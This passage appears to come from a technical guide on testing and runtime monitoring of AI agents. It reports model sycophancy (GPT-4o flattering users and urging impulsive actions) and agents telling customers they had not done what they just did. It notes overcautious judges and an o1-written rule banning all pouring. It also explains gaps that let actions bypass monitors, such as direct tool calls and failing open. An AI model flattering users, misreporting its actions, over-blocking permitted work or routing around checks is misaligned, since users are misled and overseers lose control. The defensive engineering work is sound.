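Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs, d is the difference between the two average fingerprints, and S describes how much the numbers in a fingerprint normally vary, separately and together. A difference of two steps therefore counts more if the agent nearly always takes the same number of steps than if the number varies widely.

A changed fingerprint could reveal that a refund agent has stopped looking up earlier refunds first. The test conversations would miss this because no customer in them has had an earlier refund, so the agent would still reach the right outcome and every run would pass. But a changed fingerprint does not show that the agent is worse, since it may have found a shorter route that is just as safe. It is a good reason for a team to read some traces, but a poor reason to block a release automatically.

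*AgentAssay* reports that fingerprints had 86% power to detect changes in behaviour, compared with 0% for pass/fail tests. However, the pass rate stayed at 100% throughout, so pass/fail tests had no drop to detect. Bhardwaj had not yet run the planned experiments with deliberately introduced regressions. Those experiments are needed to measure how many real regressions fingerprints would catch and how often they would flag harmless variation.

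### Why old traces cannot test a new version

*AgentAssay* reports its largest saving, 100%, for a system that reuses recorded traces and makes no new runs. That system cannot show whether a change has made the agent worse.

Suppose the old agent asked customers for their order number, and a new prompt makes the agent search by email address instead. A recorded conversation contains no result for that search, and the customer's next message answers a request for the order number, which the new agent never made. From that point on, the recording provides no evidence about the new version.

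Bhardwaj acknowledges that comparing two versions requires fresh runs of the new one. Stored traces of the old version can still provide the baseline, which halves the number of runs. But if a provider has since updated the model or a tool, the baseline is out of date, and the comparison would mix the team's own change with the provider's.

Old traces are better suited to testing the parts around the agent. A team can run a new rule or grader over them, as Yu and colleagues did when they caught the inverted rule about phone bills. It can also send the recorded tool calls through a new permission check to see which it would block. In Bhardwaj's example, the cost of checking a support agent falls from $750 to $11.10, partly because 35 of the 50 scenarios use only stored traces. Those 35 scenarios don't show the team how the changed agent behaves.

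### When the grader is wrong

The calculations so far depend on the pipeline correctly distinguishing good runs from bad ones. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, note that an agent may give different but equally acceptable answers to the same request, and that many failures show up only in the trace. A grader therefore has to accept legitimate variation while still catching faults, and it will sometimes reject good runs and pass bad ones.

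Let a be the false-accept rate, the share of bad runs that the grader passes, and r the false-reject rate, the share of good runs that it fails. If the agent's true success rate is s, the pipeline measures

s(1 − r) + (1 − s)a.

With a = 20% and r = 5%, an agent that succeeds 95% of the time appears to succeed about 91% of the time, and one that succeeds 85% of the time appears to succeed about 84% of the time. The difference shrinks from 10 percentage points to 7.5. Running more tests doesn't correct this, because it only makes the estimate of the apparent success rate more precise.

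Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how often the checks in their own catalogue of agent tasks wrongly accepted or rejected work, after repairing the 47 faulty ones. They ruined files that a check had accepted, for example by emptying them or replacing the text with filler. To avoid favouring the checks, they barred the program that did the damage from reading any check's code. The repaired checks accepted none of 171 ruined files and rejected none of 62 harmlessly altered ones. Five AI agents, which knew each task's purpose but could not see its check, also wrote 38 subtler defects. These defects exposed 16 faults in the checks, and after repairs the checks accepted none of the 38.

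Those zeros are weak evidence of how the checks handle new kinds of defect, because Bhardwaj and colleagues had used the same damaged files to guide their repairs. They therefore left the checks unchanged and tested them on files damaged in a new way, with the structure kept but the content removed. The checks accepted 14 of 60 such files, or 23%. One was a data-processing agreement with every required heading but no text under any heading. The team had earlier fixed this fault in a check for another kind of document, but had not applied the fix to three similar checks.

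The 23% comes from one catalogue's checks on one kind of damage, so it is not a typical error rate for graders of agent conversations. The shop could still use the same method to test its own grader, by inserting errors that the grader's author has not seen into graded conversations and counting how many the grader misses.

It should also count the cases that the grader can't judge. At one stage, 84 of the catalogue's 233 altered files produced "could not run" instead of a verdict, because the checks treated an empty or malformed file as a fault in the checking system. The false-accept rate excluded these hard cases, which is partly why it looked perfect.

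Bhardwaj and colleagues also prove that if a run must pass both a fixed check and a language model judge, adding the judge can't let through a bad run that the fixed check would have rejected. An attacker who persuades the judge still has to get past the fixed check. However, the judge may reject good runs. For R3, this protects the amount and the deadline, which a fixed check can compare with the shop's records, but not the free-form sentences, which only the judge checks.

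### Releases that passed their checks

Even a perfect grader can assess only the behaviour that somebody chose to test. According to Huo and colleagues, there is no widely accepted standard for how much an agent's test suite should cover. They cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7% to 8% of tests concerned requirements such as security, performance and resilience.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main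 reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update did well on OpenAI's evaluation datasets, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched the update. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and changed the system prompt that night. A full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours.

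OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although its published guidelines for model behaviour already discouraged it. Repeating the existing tests would not have revealed the problem, and the user trial may have hidden it, since people often like a model that agrees with them. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests. It also said that behavioural problems could now block a launch on testers' judgement alone, even when the measurements look good.

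The faults that degraded Claude in August and September 2025 came from the servers that run the models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping bugs:

- A routing error from 5 August sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long inputs. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. A routine change to how servers shared the load on 29 August made this worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%.
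- A wrong setting on 25 August sometimes gave a high probability to words that should hardly ever appear, so an English answer might suddenly contain Thai characters.
- New code for choosing the next word exposed a compiler bug that could drop the most probable word from consideration. An earlier workaround had hidden the bug, and Anthropic had removed it in the belief that the new code had fixed the cause.

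On 12 September, more than five weeks after the routing error began, Anthropic announced in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that engineers had found the causes. Anthropic says it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and that these missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

Such tests had little chance of detecting the routing error at first. Even if every misrouted request had failed, an error affecting 0.8% of requests would lower a 95% success rate only to 94.2%. Detecting that drop takes about 15,000 runs before and after the change. By the end of August, a much smaller test could have found the error, but only if it ran on the servers customers were using. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also added a test that can detect unexpected characters from a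 single bad answer.

Anthropic had another such incident in spring 2026, when the three edits to Claude Code described earlier passed its checks. Anthropic found the 3% drop from the new prompt line only after release, by removing lines from the prompt one at a time and using a broader set of evaluations. The company now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for each affected model whenever it changes the prompt. It will also be more gradual in releasing changes that might reduce the agent's intelligence.

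The bug that kept deleting old reasoning after an idle hour needed a different check. An unrelated display change hid it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public build, and Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. A test could have resumed an idle session, run three more turns and confirmed that the reasoning from the first was still in the model's input on the third. The fault was in ordinary code, so this test would have given the same result every time and needed only one run.

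## How does a monitor judge a running agent?

Customers will have conversations that no test covered, so the shop also has to check its agent while it runs. Runtime verification does this by comparing each trace with a specification as the trace grows. It needs no model of how the agent behaves, but its verdict covers only the run it observes. A team writes a precise property, collects the events it mentions, and evaluates the trace again after each event. *Runtime Verification of Learning Properties for Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho, 2023) adds that collecting events should disturb the running system as little as possible.

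### R1 as a state machine

For R1, the monitor has to recognise a manager's approval and a refund above $200. It can ignore everything else, and it doesn't have to store the conversation. For each order, it keeps one of three states:

| Current state | After an approval | After a large refund | After anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | Approved | Violated | No approval |
| Approved | Approved | No approval | Approved |
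| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

Every order starts in "no approval". Two traces show the machine at work:

| Step | Good trace | State | Bad trace | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent looks up the order | No approval | The agent looks up the order | No approval |
| 2 | A manager approves a refund | Approved | A manager approves a refund | Approved |
| 3 | The agent refunds $250 | No approval | The agent refunds $250 | No approval |
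| 4 | The agent sends a confirmation | No approval | The agent sends a confirmation | No approval |
| 5 | The customer says thank you | No approval | The agent refunds $250 again | Violated |

The first refund uses up the approval, so the second one breaks the rule.

An order can outlast a conversation, so the shop should store the monitor's state with the order. Otherwise, if a manager approves a refund on Monday and the agent pays it in a new conversation on Tuesday, the monitor will have no record of the approval and will wrongly report a violation.

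With a machine this small, mistakes are more likely in the code that turns tool calls into events. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) ran recorded traces from AgentDojo through an existing temporal-logic monitor and used keywords to recognise the events. The keyword "ack", meant to find approvals, also matched unrelated Slack tools. After they fixed this and a second matching error, the monitor flagged 70.1% of successful attacks, up from 61.6%.

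The corrected monitor still flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. In AgentDojo, the user writes one message and the agent works alone after that, so the traces contain no approvals. A rule against paying without earlier approval therefore forbids every payment.

The same rules can run on stored traces and on live ones. *AgentLTL* (2026) uses one rule language for both, so a team doesn't have to maintain two versions of R1 that could diverge.

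### True, false or undecided

After step 4 of the good trace, the agent has not broken R1, but it still could. To cover such cases, *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes by Bollig (2026), gives a monitor three possible verdicts: "true" if every possible continuation of the trace satisfies the property, "false" if every continuation violates it, and "?" otherwise. Once the monitor reports "true" or "false", no later event can change the verdict. For R1, the verdict is "false" in the state "violated" and "?" in the other two states. It becomes "true" only when the shop closes the order and no further refund is possible.

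The rule F confirmed requires the agent to eventually send a confirmation. The monitor reports "true" as soon as the agent sends one. Until then it reports "?", however long the customer has waited, because the next step could be the confirmation. No finite trace can refute the rule as long as the conversation may continue.

A property is monitorable if, from every point in every trace, some continuation would lead to a definite verdict. F confirmed is monitorable because a confirmation would make the verdict "true". The more useful rule that a confirmation eventually follows every refund, G(refund → F confirmed), is not monitorable. Its monitor would report "?" forever, never "false" because a late confirmation is always possible, and never "true" because another refund could always go unconfirmed.

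R2's limit of ten steps solves the problem. A refund starts a countdown at ten, each step without a confirmation subtracts one, and a confirmation clears it. The verdict is "false" if the countdown reaches zero or the conversation ends while it is running. One countdown per order is enough, because if the agent issues a second refund for the same order before confirming the first, a confirmation in time for the first is also in time for the second.

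Countdowns are prone to off-by-one errors. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses a countdown to monitor traffic rules such as stopping within a set time at a yellow light. Its published transition table accepts a response one step after the deadline, so a monitor built from that table with a limit of ten steps would allow eleven.

A limit in steps also fails if the agent hangs after paying, because the countdown advances only when the agent takes a step. The shop should add a limit in minutes, with a timer that sends the monitor an event when the time runs out.

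A "?" is not very informative on a dashboard. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes a way to split it into "presumably true" and "presumably false". The dashboard would then show "presumably true" for an order that has not violated R1 so far, and "presumably false" for one whose customer is still waiting for a confirmation.

### Estimating the chance of failure

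The monitor for R1 reports a violation when it happens. A team may also want to know how likely a session is to go wrong later on. Koohestani (2025), in *AgentGuard*, proposes to estimate this from the agent's past behaviour:

1. Code around the agent records each tool call and its result. The developers define a small number of states, such as "collecting information", and the code reports each move from one state to another.
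2. A second program counts how often each action in each state led to each next state, and turns the counts into probabilities.
3. A probabilistic model checker, a program that calculates the chances of reaching particular states, works out quantities such as the probability of success.
4. If a result crosses a limit, the system alerts a person or triggers an automatic response.

Suppose the shop uses two working states, "finding the order" and "deciding", and that past sessions moved between states as follows:

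| From | To finding | To deciding | To resolved | To failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the order | 20% | 75% | 0% | 5% |
| Deciding | 10% | 0% | 85% | 5% |

Let x be the chance that a session now in "finding the order" eventually fails, and y the same for "deciding". Then

x = 0.20x + 0.75y + 0.05
y = 0.10x + 0.05,

which gives x ≈ 12% and y ≈ 6%.

This example treats the agent's habits as fixed. AgentGuard's model, a Markov decision process, separates the agent's choice of tool from what the tool returns. The checker considers every way of choosing tools and reports the highest or lowest probability among them. Koohestani's main example is the highest probability of success, which assumes that the agent always makes the best choice, so an agent that habitually chooses badly could look healthy. For a warning, the shop should ask for the highest probability of failure, or use the agent's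 actual choices as in the table.

Koohestani demonstrates the prototype on RepairAgent, an agent that fixes software bugs with 14 tools. RepairAgent's existing phases, such as understanding the bug and trying a fix, serve as the states. In the example, after forming a hypothesis the agent searches the codebase 75% of the time and looks for similar function calls 25% of the time. A very high expected number of remaining cycles would suggest that the agent is stuck in a loop. The demonstration shows that the parts fit together, but Koohestani does not measure how well the estimates predict failure.

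The monitor's estimates depend on whether the states capture the conditions that affect risk. Suppose the lookup of earlier refunds has failed in 10% of visits to "deciding", and 32% of those visits lead straight to failure, compared with 2% of the others. The average is the 5% in the table, so the monitor reports the same 6% risk for every session in that state, whether or not the lookup failed. Making "lookup failed" a separate state would fix this, but someone has to think of adding it.

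*TriCEGAR*, a follow-up by Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues (2026), calls hand-written states brittle and uses a program to learn states from traces instead. The program splits a state wherever a recorded variable helps predict the agent's next tool call. This method would miss the failed lookups if the agent issues the refund either way. In a test on 1,000 normal and 1,000 altered traces of file operations, the system detected unusual trace lengths and ratios of reading to writing, but raised many false alarms about the ratios. A planned step to refine the states was not yet finished.

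Adding states also leaves less data for each one. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) tried ProbGuard without hand-written conditions, with each kind of activity as a state, and found too few visits to each state for reliable estimates.

The estimates also assume that the agent's behaviour is stable. If 5% of 10,000 visits to a state led to failure, and a model update raises the rate to 20%, the estimated rate after 500 more visits is only 5.7%. The shop can restart the counts after each known change, but it then has little data when it most needs a warning.

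A team can test some of these assumptions before relying on the estimates. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits a model to half of the traces and checks it against the other half. It tests whether using the previous state as well as the current one improves the predictions, and whether the predicted number of steps to success matches the observed number. The fitted models matched the held-out half in all seven sets of controlled traces, but the paper leaves tests on raw traces from τ-bench and similar benchmarks to future work.

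The alarm threshold can greatly affect how often a monitor raises false alarms. In a driving simulator, Wang and colleagues' monitor raised an alarm when the estimated probability of staying safe fell below a threshold. It flagged none of the safe runs with the threshold at 30%, 75% of them at 50%, and all of them at 70%. They had learned each model from only 30 traces. They calculate that a basic statistical guarantee for the driving models would need between 185 and 1,016 traces, and that guarantee would not cover badly chosen states.

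### When a model has to judge meaning

No state machine can decide whether "you have 90 days to return this" contradicts the refund policy. For R3, the monitor can send each reply to a second language model that acts as a judge. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 1% of acceptable replies and its errors are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in a session of 20 replies is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

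If the shop has 1,000 sessions a day and ten of them contain a real contradiction, the judge will wrongly flag about 180 of the others. If it catches eight of the ten, reviewers have to read nearly 190 sessions to find them. A stricter threshold might flag only 1% of the good sessions but catch only four of the ten bad ones. Reviewers would then read about 14 sessions a day. The better choice depends on how much a review costs and how much harm a wrong promise does.

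Real errors are rarely independent. A judge that applies the policy on sale items incorrectly will probably flag every reply about them, so its false alarms cluster in a few sessions. The same 1% error rate per reply could then affect far fewer than 18% of sessions. The shop therefore has to measure false alarms per session.

Judges also differ in the kinds of mistake they make. *CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) planted violations of company guidelines in 318 simulated contact-centre conversations. GPT-5, which newer models have replaced, caught 78% to 84% of the violating replies, depending on the industry. But it judged every reply correctly, including which guideline applied, in only 28% to 47% of conversations. The study selected violations that another judge had missed, so everyday violations may be easier to catch.

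The judge in *PROBE* (2026) flagged 159 of 207 cases as violations, while human reviewers found violations in 42. The judge missed only four of those 42, but 121 of its flags were wrong.

A judge needs to see the agent's tool calls as well as its text. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested agents on banking rules and found 287 conversations with a violation. In 26.1% of these, two judges agreed that the agent had denied doing something it had just done. Typically, the agent processed a credit withdrawal after the deadline and then told the customer that the withdrawal period had expired. That reply looks correct to a judge that can't see the tool call.

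The judge also needs the policy. The bank's manual required agents to describe certain transfers as "under standard processing", and the judges often labelled this wording misleading.

Someone also has to act on the judge's verdict. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a coffee brand's ordering agent. The agent's test system had a judge score every conversation, but the scores did not count toward the overall pass or fail result, so a conversation could pass no matter how badly the judge rated it.

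A team can choose a threshold by calibrating the judge on traces that people have labelled. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) does this for whole sessions, so its method doesn't require independent errors. To apply the method to R3, the team takes past sessions without a contradiction and records the judge's highest suspicion score in each one. The team then sets the threshold above nearly all of these scores.

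The number of labelled sessions limits what the team can claim. To be 95% confident that at most 5% of good sessions will raise an alarm, the team needs at least 59 good sessions, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. For a limit of 1%, it needs 299. With only the minimum number, the threshold has to equal the highest score in the set. More labelled sessions allow a lower threshold, which catches more violations.

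This procedure limits false alarms but not missed violations. The team has to count misses separately, on labelled sessions that contain contradictions. Sadhuka and colleagues note that a team can reverse the method to limit misses instead. Either way, the guarantee assumes that new sessions resemble the labelled ones, so the team needs new labels whenever it changes the judge or updates the agent.

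### Drift across sessions

Some problems show up only across many sessions. If the judge used to flag 2% of sessions and now flags 5%, something has changed, even if each flag looks ordinary. Drift detection looks for such shifts.

The shop first needs a baseline, such as the 2% it measured over several weeks in which reviewers found the agent's work acceptable. It then picks a rate that it wants to detect quickly, say 5%. The cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running score much like the one in Wald's test. For these two rates, a flagged session adds about 29 times as much as an unflagged one subtracts:

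flagged: new score = old score + 29
not flagged: new score = old score − 1, but never below 0.

At the baseline rate, the score falls by 0.4 points per session on average and keeps returning to zero, while at 5% it rises by 0.5 points per session. Without the floor at zero, months of good sessions would push the score so low that a new fault could go unnoticed for months.

The alarm level sets the balance between delay and false alarms. If sessions are independent, the averages are:

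| Alarm level | Sessions between false alarms at 2% | Sessions needed to detect a rise to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points | about 2,400 | about 160 |
| 150 points | about 13,400 | about 260 |

With 1,000 sessions a day, the higher level reduces false alarms from one every two or three days to one every two weeks, but it delays a real alarm by about two and a half hours.

Smaller shifts are much harder to detect. The score tends to rise only if the judge flags more than one session in 30, or 3.3%. The routing error on Anthropic's servers in August 2025 affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. If a similar fault caused flags in an extra 0.8% of the shop's sessions, the rate would rise from 2% to 2.8%, and the score would still fall on average. The shop could run a second test tuned to smaller shifts, but that test would take longer to detect a problem.

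If the shop updates the baseline automatically every day, a slow decline becomes part of the baseline and never triggers an alarm. Without any updates, though, the Christmas rush or a deliberate change to the agent may trigger an alarm every time. A reasonable compromise is to set a new baseline only after a person has reviewed the agent's recent work.

A drift alarm can go off when the agent hasn't violated anything. For example, a sale on expensive items can double the number of large refunds even though each one has its own approval. An alarm can also come from a change in the judge, which the shop can check by having the current judge rescore old sessions. If it flags more of them than were flagged the first time, the judge is at least partly responsible. Conversely, a single refund without approval violates R1 even if every average stays the same.

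A team can also turn a limit on a statistic into a specification, for example that the judge flags at most 3% of the last 1,000 sessions. Exceeding the limit would violate that specification even if every session complied with R1 to R3. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, notes that basic temporal logic can't naturally express such a rate because it has no arithmetic. The monitor needs a counter or a more expressive specification language.

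## Can a violation be stopped before it takes effect?

The monitor in the previous section reported the second $250 refund after the customer had received the money. To prevent such a refund, the shop has to hold the agent's tool call and run it only if a check permits it.

*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) describes AgenticRV, software that connects monitors to a running agent. It works with LangGraph (a framework for building agents), MCP, and A2A, a protocol through which agents delegate tasks to one another. AgenticRV can hold a tool call until the monitor returns a verdict, or it can watch passively and let the action go ahead whatever the verdict. The passive mode can report an MCP request before forwarding it, but it forwards the request regardless.

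Amazon's AgentCore Policy, a service that checks agents' tool calls, lets a team switch between logging a policy's decisions and enforcing them. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes how to try out a new policy on live traffic by only logging its decisions. The service counts the requests whose outcome the policy would have changed. If the count stays at zero, enforcing the policy should not block current traffic. A separate switch covers the whole set of policies. While it is set to logging, the service blocks nothing, even if every individual policy has the status "active".

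### What the check has to receive

Suppose the shop's monitor receives approvals and large refunds, but not order numbers. Two different histories then look the same to it:

- A manager approves a refund on order A, and the agent requests a large refund on order A.
- A manager approves a refund on order A, and the agent requests a large refund on order B.

R1 permits the refund in one case and forbids it in the other. The monitor receives "approval, large refund" both times, so it must get one case wrong. It could reject both requests, which is safe but denies a customer an approved refund.

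Ferrando states the general condition. Let obs(τ) be what the monitor receives from a history τ, and let b(τ) be the correct answer for that history. The observation is sufficient if, for any two histories τ and τ′ that can occur,

obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies b(τ) = b(τ′).

A monitor that always answers correctly can exist if and only if all histories that look the same to it share one correct answer, which it can then return. Even when this condition holds, developers can still make mistakes in writing the monitor.

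Filtering events can also make an observation insufficient. Suppose a rule accepts only approvals from the last six steps, and an engineer stops sending order lookups to the monitor to save time. The monitor counts only the events it receives, so it may now accept an approval that is more than six steps old. A team should recheck whether the observation is sufficient whenever it changes what a monitor receives.

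### Four assumptions behind prevention

Let u be the sequence of actions that have taken effect so far, and x the action that the agent now proposes. Let L be the set of sequences that satisfy R1. The empty sequence is in L, and cutting actions off the end of a sequence in L always leaves another sequence in L. Ferrando proves that u never leaves L under four assumptions:

1. Every action that has an effect passes through a check that can hold it.
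2. Decisions and effects happen one at a time, so the check always works from what has actually happened.
3. The check rejects x whenever u followed by x would be outside L.
4. If the check rejects an action or fails to answer, the action does not run.

The proof is by induction. The sequence starts empty, and the empty sequence is in L. Now suppose that the current sequence u is in L and the agent proposes x. If the check rejects x or fails, x doesn't run and the sequence remains u. If the check releases x, then u followed by x must be in L, because the check would otherwise have rejected x. No action can bypass the check, and no other action can take effect between the check's decision and x's effect. The sequence therefore stays in L after every step.

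Each assumption can fail in an ordinary agent system. Suppose the shop adds a tool for goodwill payments whose code calls the payment service directly. The agent can now pay out $500 without approval, and the check's log shows no violation because the check receives no event. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains that AgentCore Policy evaluates the traffic that passes through AgentCore's gateways, so it has the same limit. The shop can reduce this risk by giving the payment service's password only to code behind the check, so a tool that bypasses the check cannot pay anyone.

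Concurrent requests break the assumption that decisions and effects happen one at a time, as when two refund requests read the same unused approval. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports a similar case in which three $2,000 transfers arrive together under a $5,000 cap. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three because none has completed yet, while a rule that adds up requested transfers denies the third. For R1, the single database transaction described in the section on formal checks prevents this problem.

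A monitor can also let a bad request through because it relies on wrong information. In one of Ferrando's tests, the application labels each outgoing report as secret or harmless, and the monitor relies on that label. When the application labels a secret report as harmless, the monitor permits it.

Finally, suppose the approvals database is down, and the shop's code permits any refund whose check takes longer than two seconds. Engineers call this failing open. It keeps the service running, but anyone who can slow the check down can bypass it. A system that fails closed blocks the action instead, so customers wait for large refunds until the database is back. The shop can choose separately for each tool. A search of the public product catalogue can fail open, but a refund should fail closed. The team should recheck this setting whenever it replaces a monitor, because a new monitor that gives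 the same verdicts but times out more often can change what the agent is allowed to do.

### A rejected request is not a refund

Once the state machine for R1 reaches "violated", it stays there. This is right for a monitor that records what happened, but it causes problems if the shop uses the same machine to decide what to block. Suppose the agent requests a $250 refund before the manager has approved it. The machine moves to "violated" and the shop blocks the refund. The manager then approves, and the agent asks again. The machine is still in "violated", so the shop blocks this refund too, along with everything else the agent tries to do on that order.

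The machine counted a failed attempt as a completed action. No money moved, so the sequence of completed actions still satisfies R1. Ferrando's solution is to check at each request only whether the action would be acceptable after the actions that have taken effect. A separate audit monitor can record the failed attempt, which the shop may want if an agent keeps requesting refunds without approval.

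Resetting the machine after every rejection is not a safe alternative. If a fraud investigator has frozen an order, a reset can erase the freeze and let the next refund go through. A reset can also erase a valid approval.

Other systems also distinguish rejected calls from completed ones. ContrAgent, the system behind Xiao and colleagues' contracts, removes a rejected call from its monitor's trace. AgentCore records a denied call as an error and a completed one as a response, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*. A rule that checks the responses for an approval therefore doesn't count an approval call that another policy denied.

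### What Ferrando measured

Ferrando tested AgenticRV on an example agent that repairs computer systems after an incident and reports to outsiders. One monitor permits a repair only if an approval came within the last six steps and a backup within the last three, and it rejects any report labeled "secret". Another monitor reads each report's text and destination. A script played seven sequences of actions, which included six unsafe requests and 28 safe ones.

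| Active monitors | Unsafe requests that ran (of 6) | Safe requests blocked (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 |
| Timing only | 2 | 0 |
| Reports only | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The timing monitor missed a report to an unapproved destination and the mislabelled secret report. The report monitor missed one repair without approval and another whose approval was too old.

In another experiment, the agent received approvals through LangGraph and sent reports through MCP. When the monitors received events from both sources, along with the incident numbers, they blocked all six unsafe reports and allowed both safe ones. Without the incident numbers, they allowed one report whose approval was for a different incident, as in the example with orders A and B. When the timing monitor received only the MCP events, it blocked both safe reports because it had no record of any approval.

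These tests show that the parts work together on sequences that Ferrando wrote, but they do not measure how often a real agent would make unsafe requests or how many of them the monitors would miss. A small Llama model chose the actions in four further runs, each in a different situation, and the monitor made the intended decision every time.

Calling a monitor adds little delay. A guarded tool call took 0.30 milliseconds with no monitor, 0.57 with one and 1.17 with eight. A minimal LangGraph agent took 0.22 milliseconds to run normally and 1.33 with AgenticRV and one monitor. These monitors returned an answer immediately without checking anything. A check that queries a database or a second language model will take much longer, and Ferrando did not measure concurrent requests or monitors on other machines.

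### Rules in AgentSpec, contracts in ContrAgent

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, enforce short rules that consist of a trigger, some conditions and a response. R1 could look like this:

```
rule @large_refund
trigger issue_refund
check
    amount_above_200
    !has_unused_approval
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The conditions are Python functions that the shop has to write. `has_unused_approval` has to search the agent's history, so most of R1's logic is in ordinary code outside the rule. This rule's response, `user_inspection`, asks the user to confirm the action. That works when the agent is about to send the user's own money, but the shop's user is the customer, who wants the refund and will confirm it. The shop needs to ask a manager instead. A rule can also end the task, run a fixed action, or tell the model about the violation and have it choose another action.

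ContrAgent writes each rule, or contract, as a temporal formula over a fixed set of tests on tool calls, results and counters, so a solver can look for contracts that no conversation could satisfy together. When the agent proposes a forbidden call, ContrAgent can block it, replace it with a safe alternative or pass it to a person. It also sends the model an explanation, for example that it rejected a refund because the agent has to check the policy first.

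Blocking alone cannot enforce R2, because the agent violates it by not sending a confirmation. ContrAgent reminds the agent of any outstanding duty at the end of the session, but the agent may ignore the reminder. With AgentSpec, the shop could write a rule that automatically sends any missing confirmation when the agent finishes.

| | AgentSpec | ContrAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Test | A simulated household robot | Customer service in seven areas, such as banking and healthcare |
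| Harm without enforcement | The robot completed 0% to 79% of dangerous tasks, depending on the type of hazard | The agent handled 32% of forbidden requests correctly |
| Harm with enforcement | 0% for all ten types | 98% |
| Success on permitted tasks | Fell from 58.6% to 54.3% | Fell from 91% to 90% |
| Added time | About 1 millisecond to evaluate a rule's conditions | 0.135 seconds per task |

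The two systems were tested on different tasks and agents, so the table can't show which is better. Both also had an advantage that a shop would lack. Wang and colleagues wrote their rules from the benchmark's own descriptions of the dangers, and Xiao and colleagues built their contracts from the explicit procedures in the customer-service benchmark. ContrAgent also grew out of software made by Sponsio Labs, where Xiao works.

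AgentSpec's rules for a programming agent were less exact. The agent received 750 risky instructions and tried to run code for 422 of them. The rules flagged 333 of these programs, but reviewers found 58 of those harmless and let them run. Of the 89 programs that the rules didn't flag, 58 did not contain the fault that the instruction had asked for.

Rules written by OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, caught 87% of the risky code. One of o1's rules for the robot banned pouring any liquid, so the robot could no longer water a plant.

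Xiao and colleagues compared their contracts with two simpler methods, using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. Putting the procedures in the prompt raised correct handling of forbidden requests to 94%, but success on permitted tasks fell to 64%. Having a second model judge each call raised correct handling to 98%, but success on permitted tasks fell to 24% because the judge blocked too many calls. With a weaker agent model, correct handling of forbidden requests dropped to 45% for the prompt method but stayed at 98% for ContrAgent, whose verdict depends only on the tool calls. Under ContrAgent, the weaker agent completed 68% of permitted tasks, compared with 90% for Gemini.

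An agent also has to respond sensibly after a rejection. In the healthcare tasks, success fell from 90% to 83% because the agent didn't try again after a rejection, although it had received an explanation and could have done so. Contracts also can't block violations of rules they don't include. When Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded conversations with violations from 23 models, the contracts caught about 75%. Perfect information about whether the key action had succeeded would have added only 0.3 percentage points, so most of the misses involved rules that the contracts did not include.

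### Policies that a solver can compare

A team that edits a permission rule needs to know which requests the new version allows that the old one didn't. Tests cover only the requests that somebody thought of. Amazon designed Cedar, its open-source language for permission policies, so that a solver can compare the two versions for every possible request.

A Cedar policy either permits or forbids some kind of request. Cedar allows a request only if at least one policy permits it and none forbids it. Because the language has no general loops and keeps no memory between requests, an algorithm can answer questions about Cedar policies that Rice's theorem makes undecidable for programs in general.

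AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives an example with bulk discounts. The old policy permits a discount on orders of at least 50 units, unless they include limited-edition products. The new policy makes the exception apply only to orders of more than 200 units. Let q be the number of units, and let E be true if the order includes limited-edition products. The policies become

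old: q ≥ 50 ∧ ¬E
new: q ≥ 50 ∧ ¬(E ∧ q > 200),

where ∧ means "and". To find a request that only the new policy permits, the solver looks for values that make "new" true and "old" false. Since q must be at least 50, "old" can be false only if E is true, and "new" then requires q ≤ 200. The solver is left with

E ∧ 50 ≤ q ≤ 200,

and an order for 73 limited-edition units is one solution. The solver also tries the reverse, a request that only the old policy permits, and finds that none exists. The new policy is therefore strictly more permissive, although the edit added a condition and might look like a tightening to a reviewer.

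*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) reports that translating and solving such questions took 75 milliseconds on average for its example applications. Amazon has proved in Lean that the translation into formulas is correct. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* presents a free command-line tool that labels a policy change as equivalent, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable. In one example, a programmer splits a photo-sharing policy into three parts for readability. The tool reports that the new version is less permissive, because owners can no longer view their own private photos.

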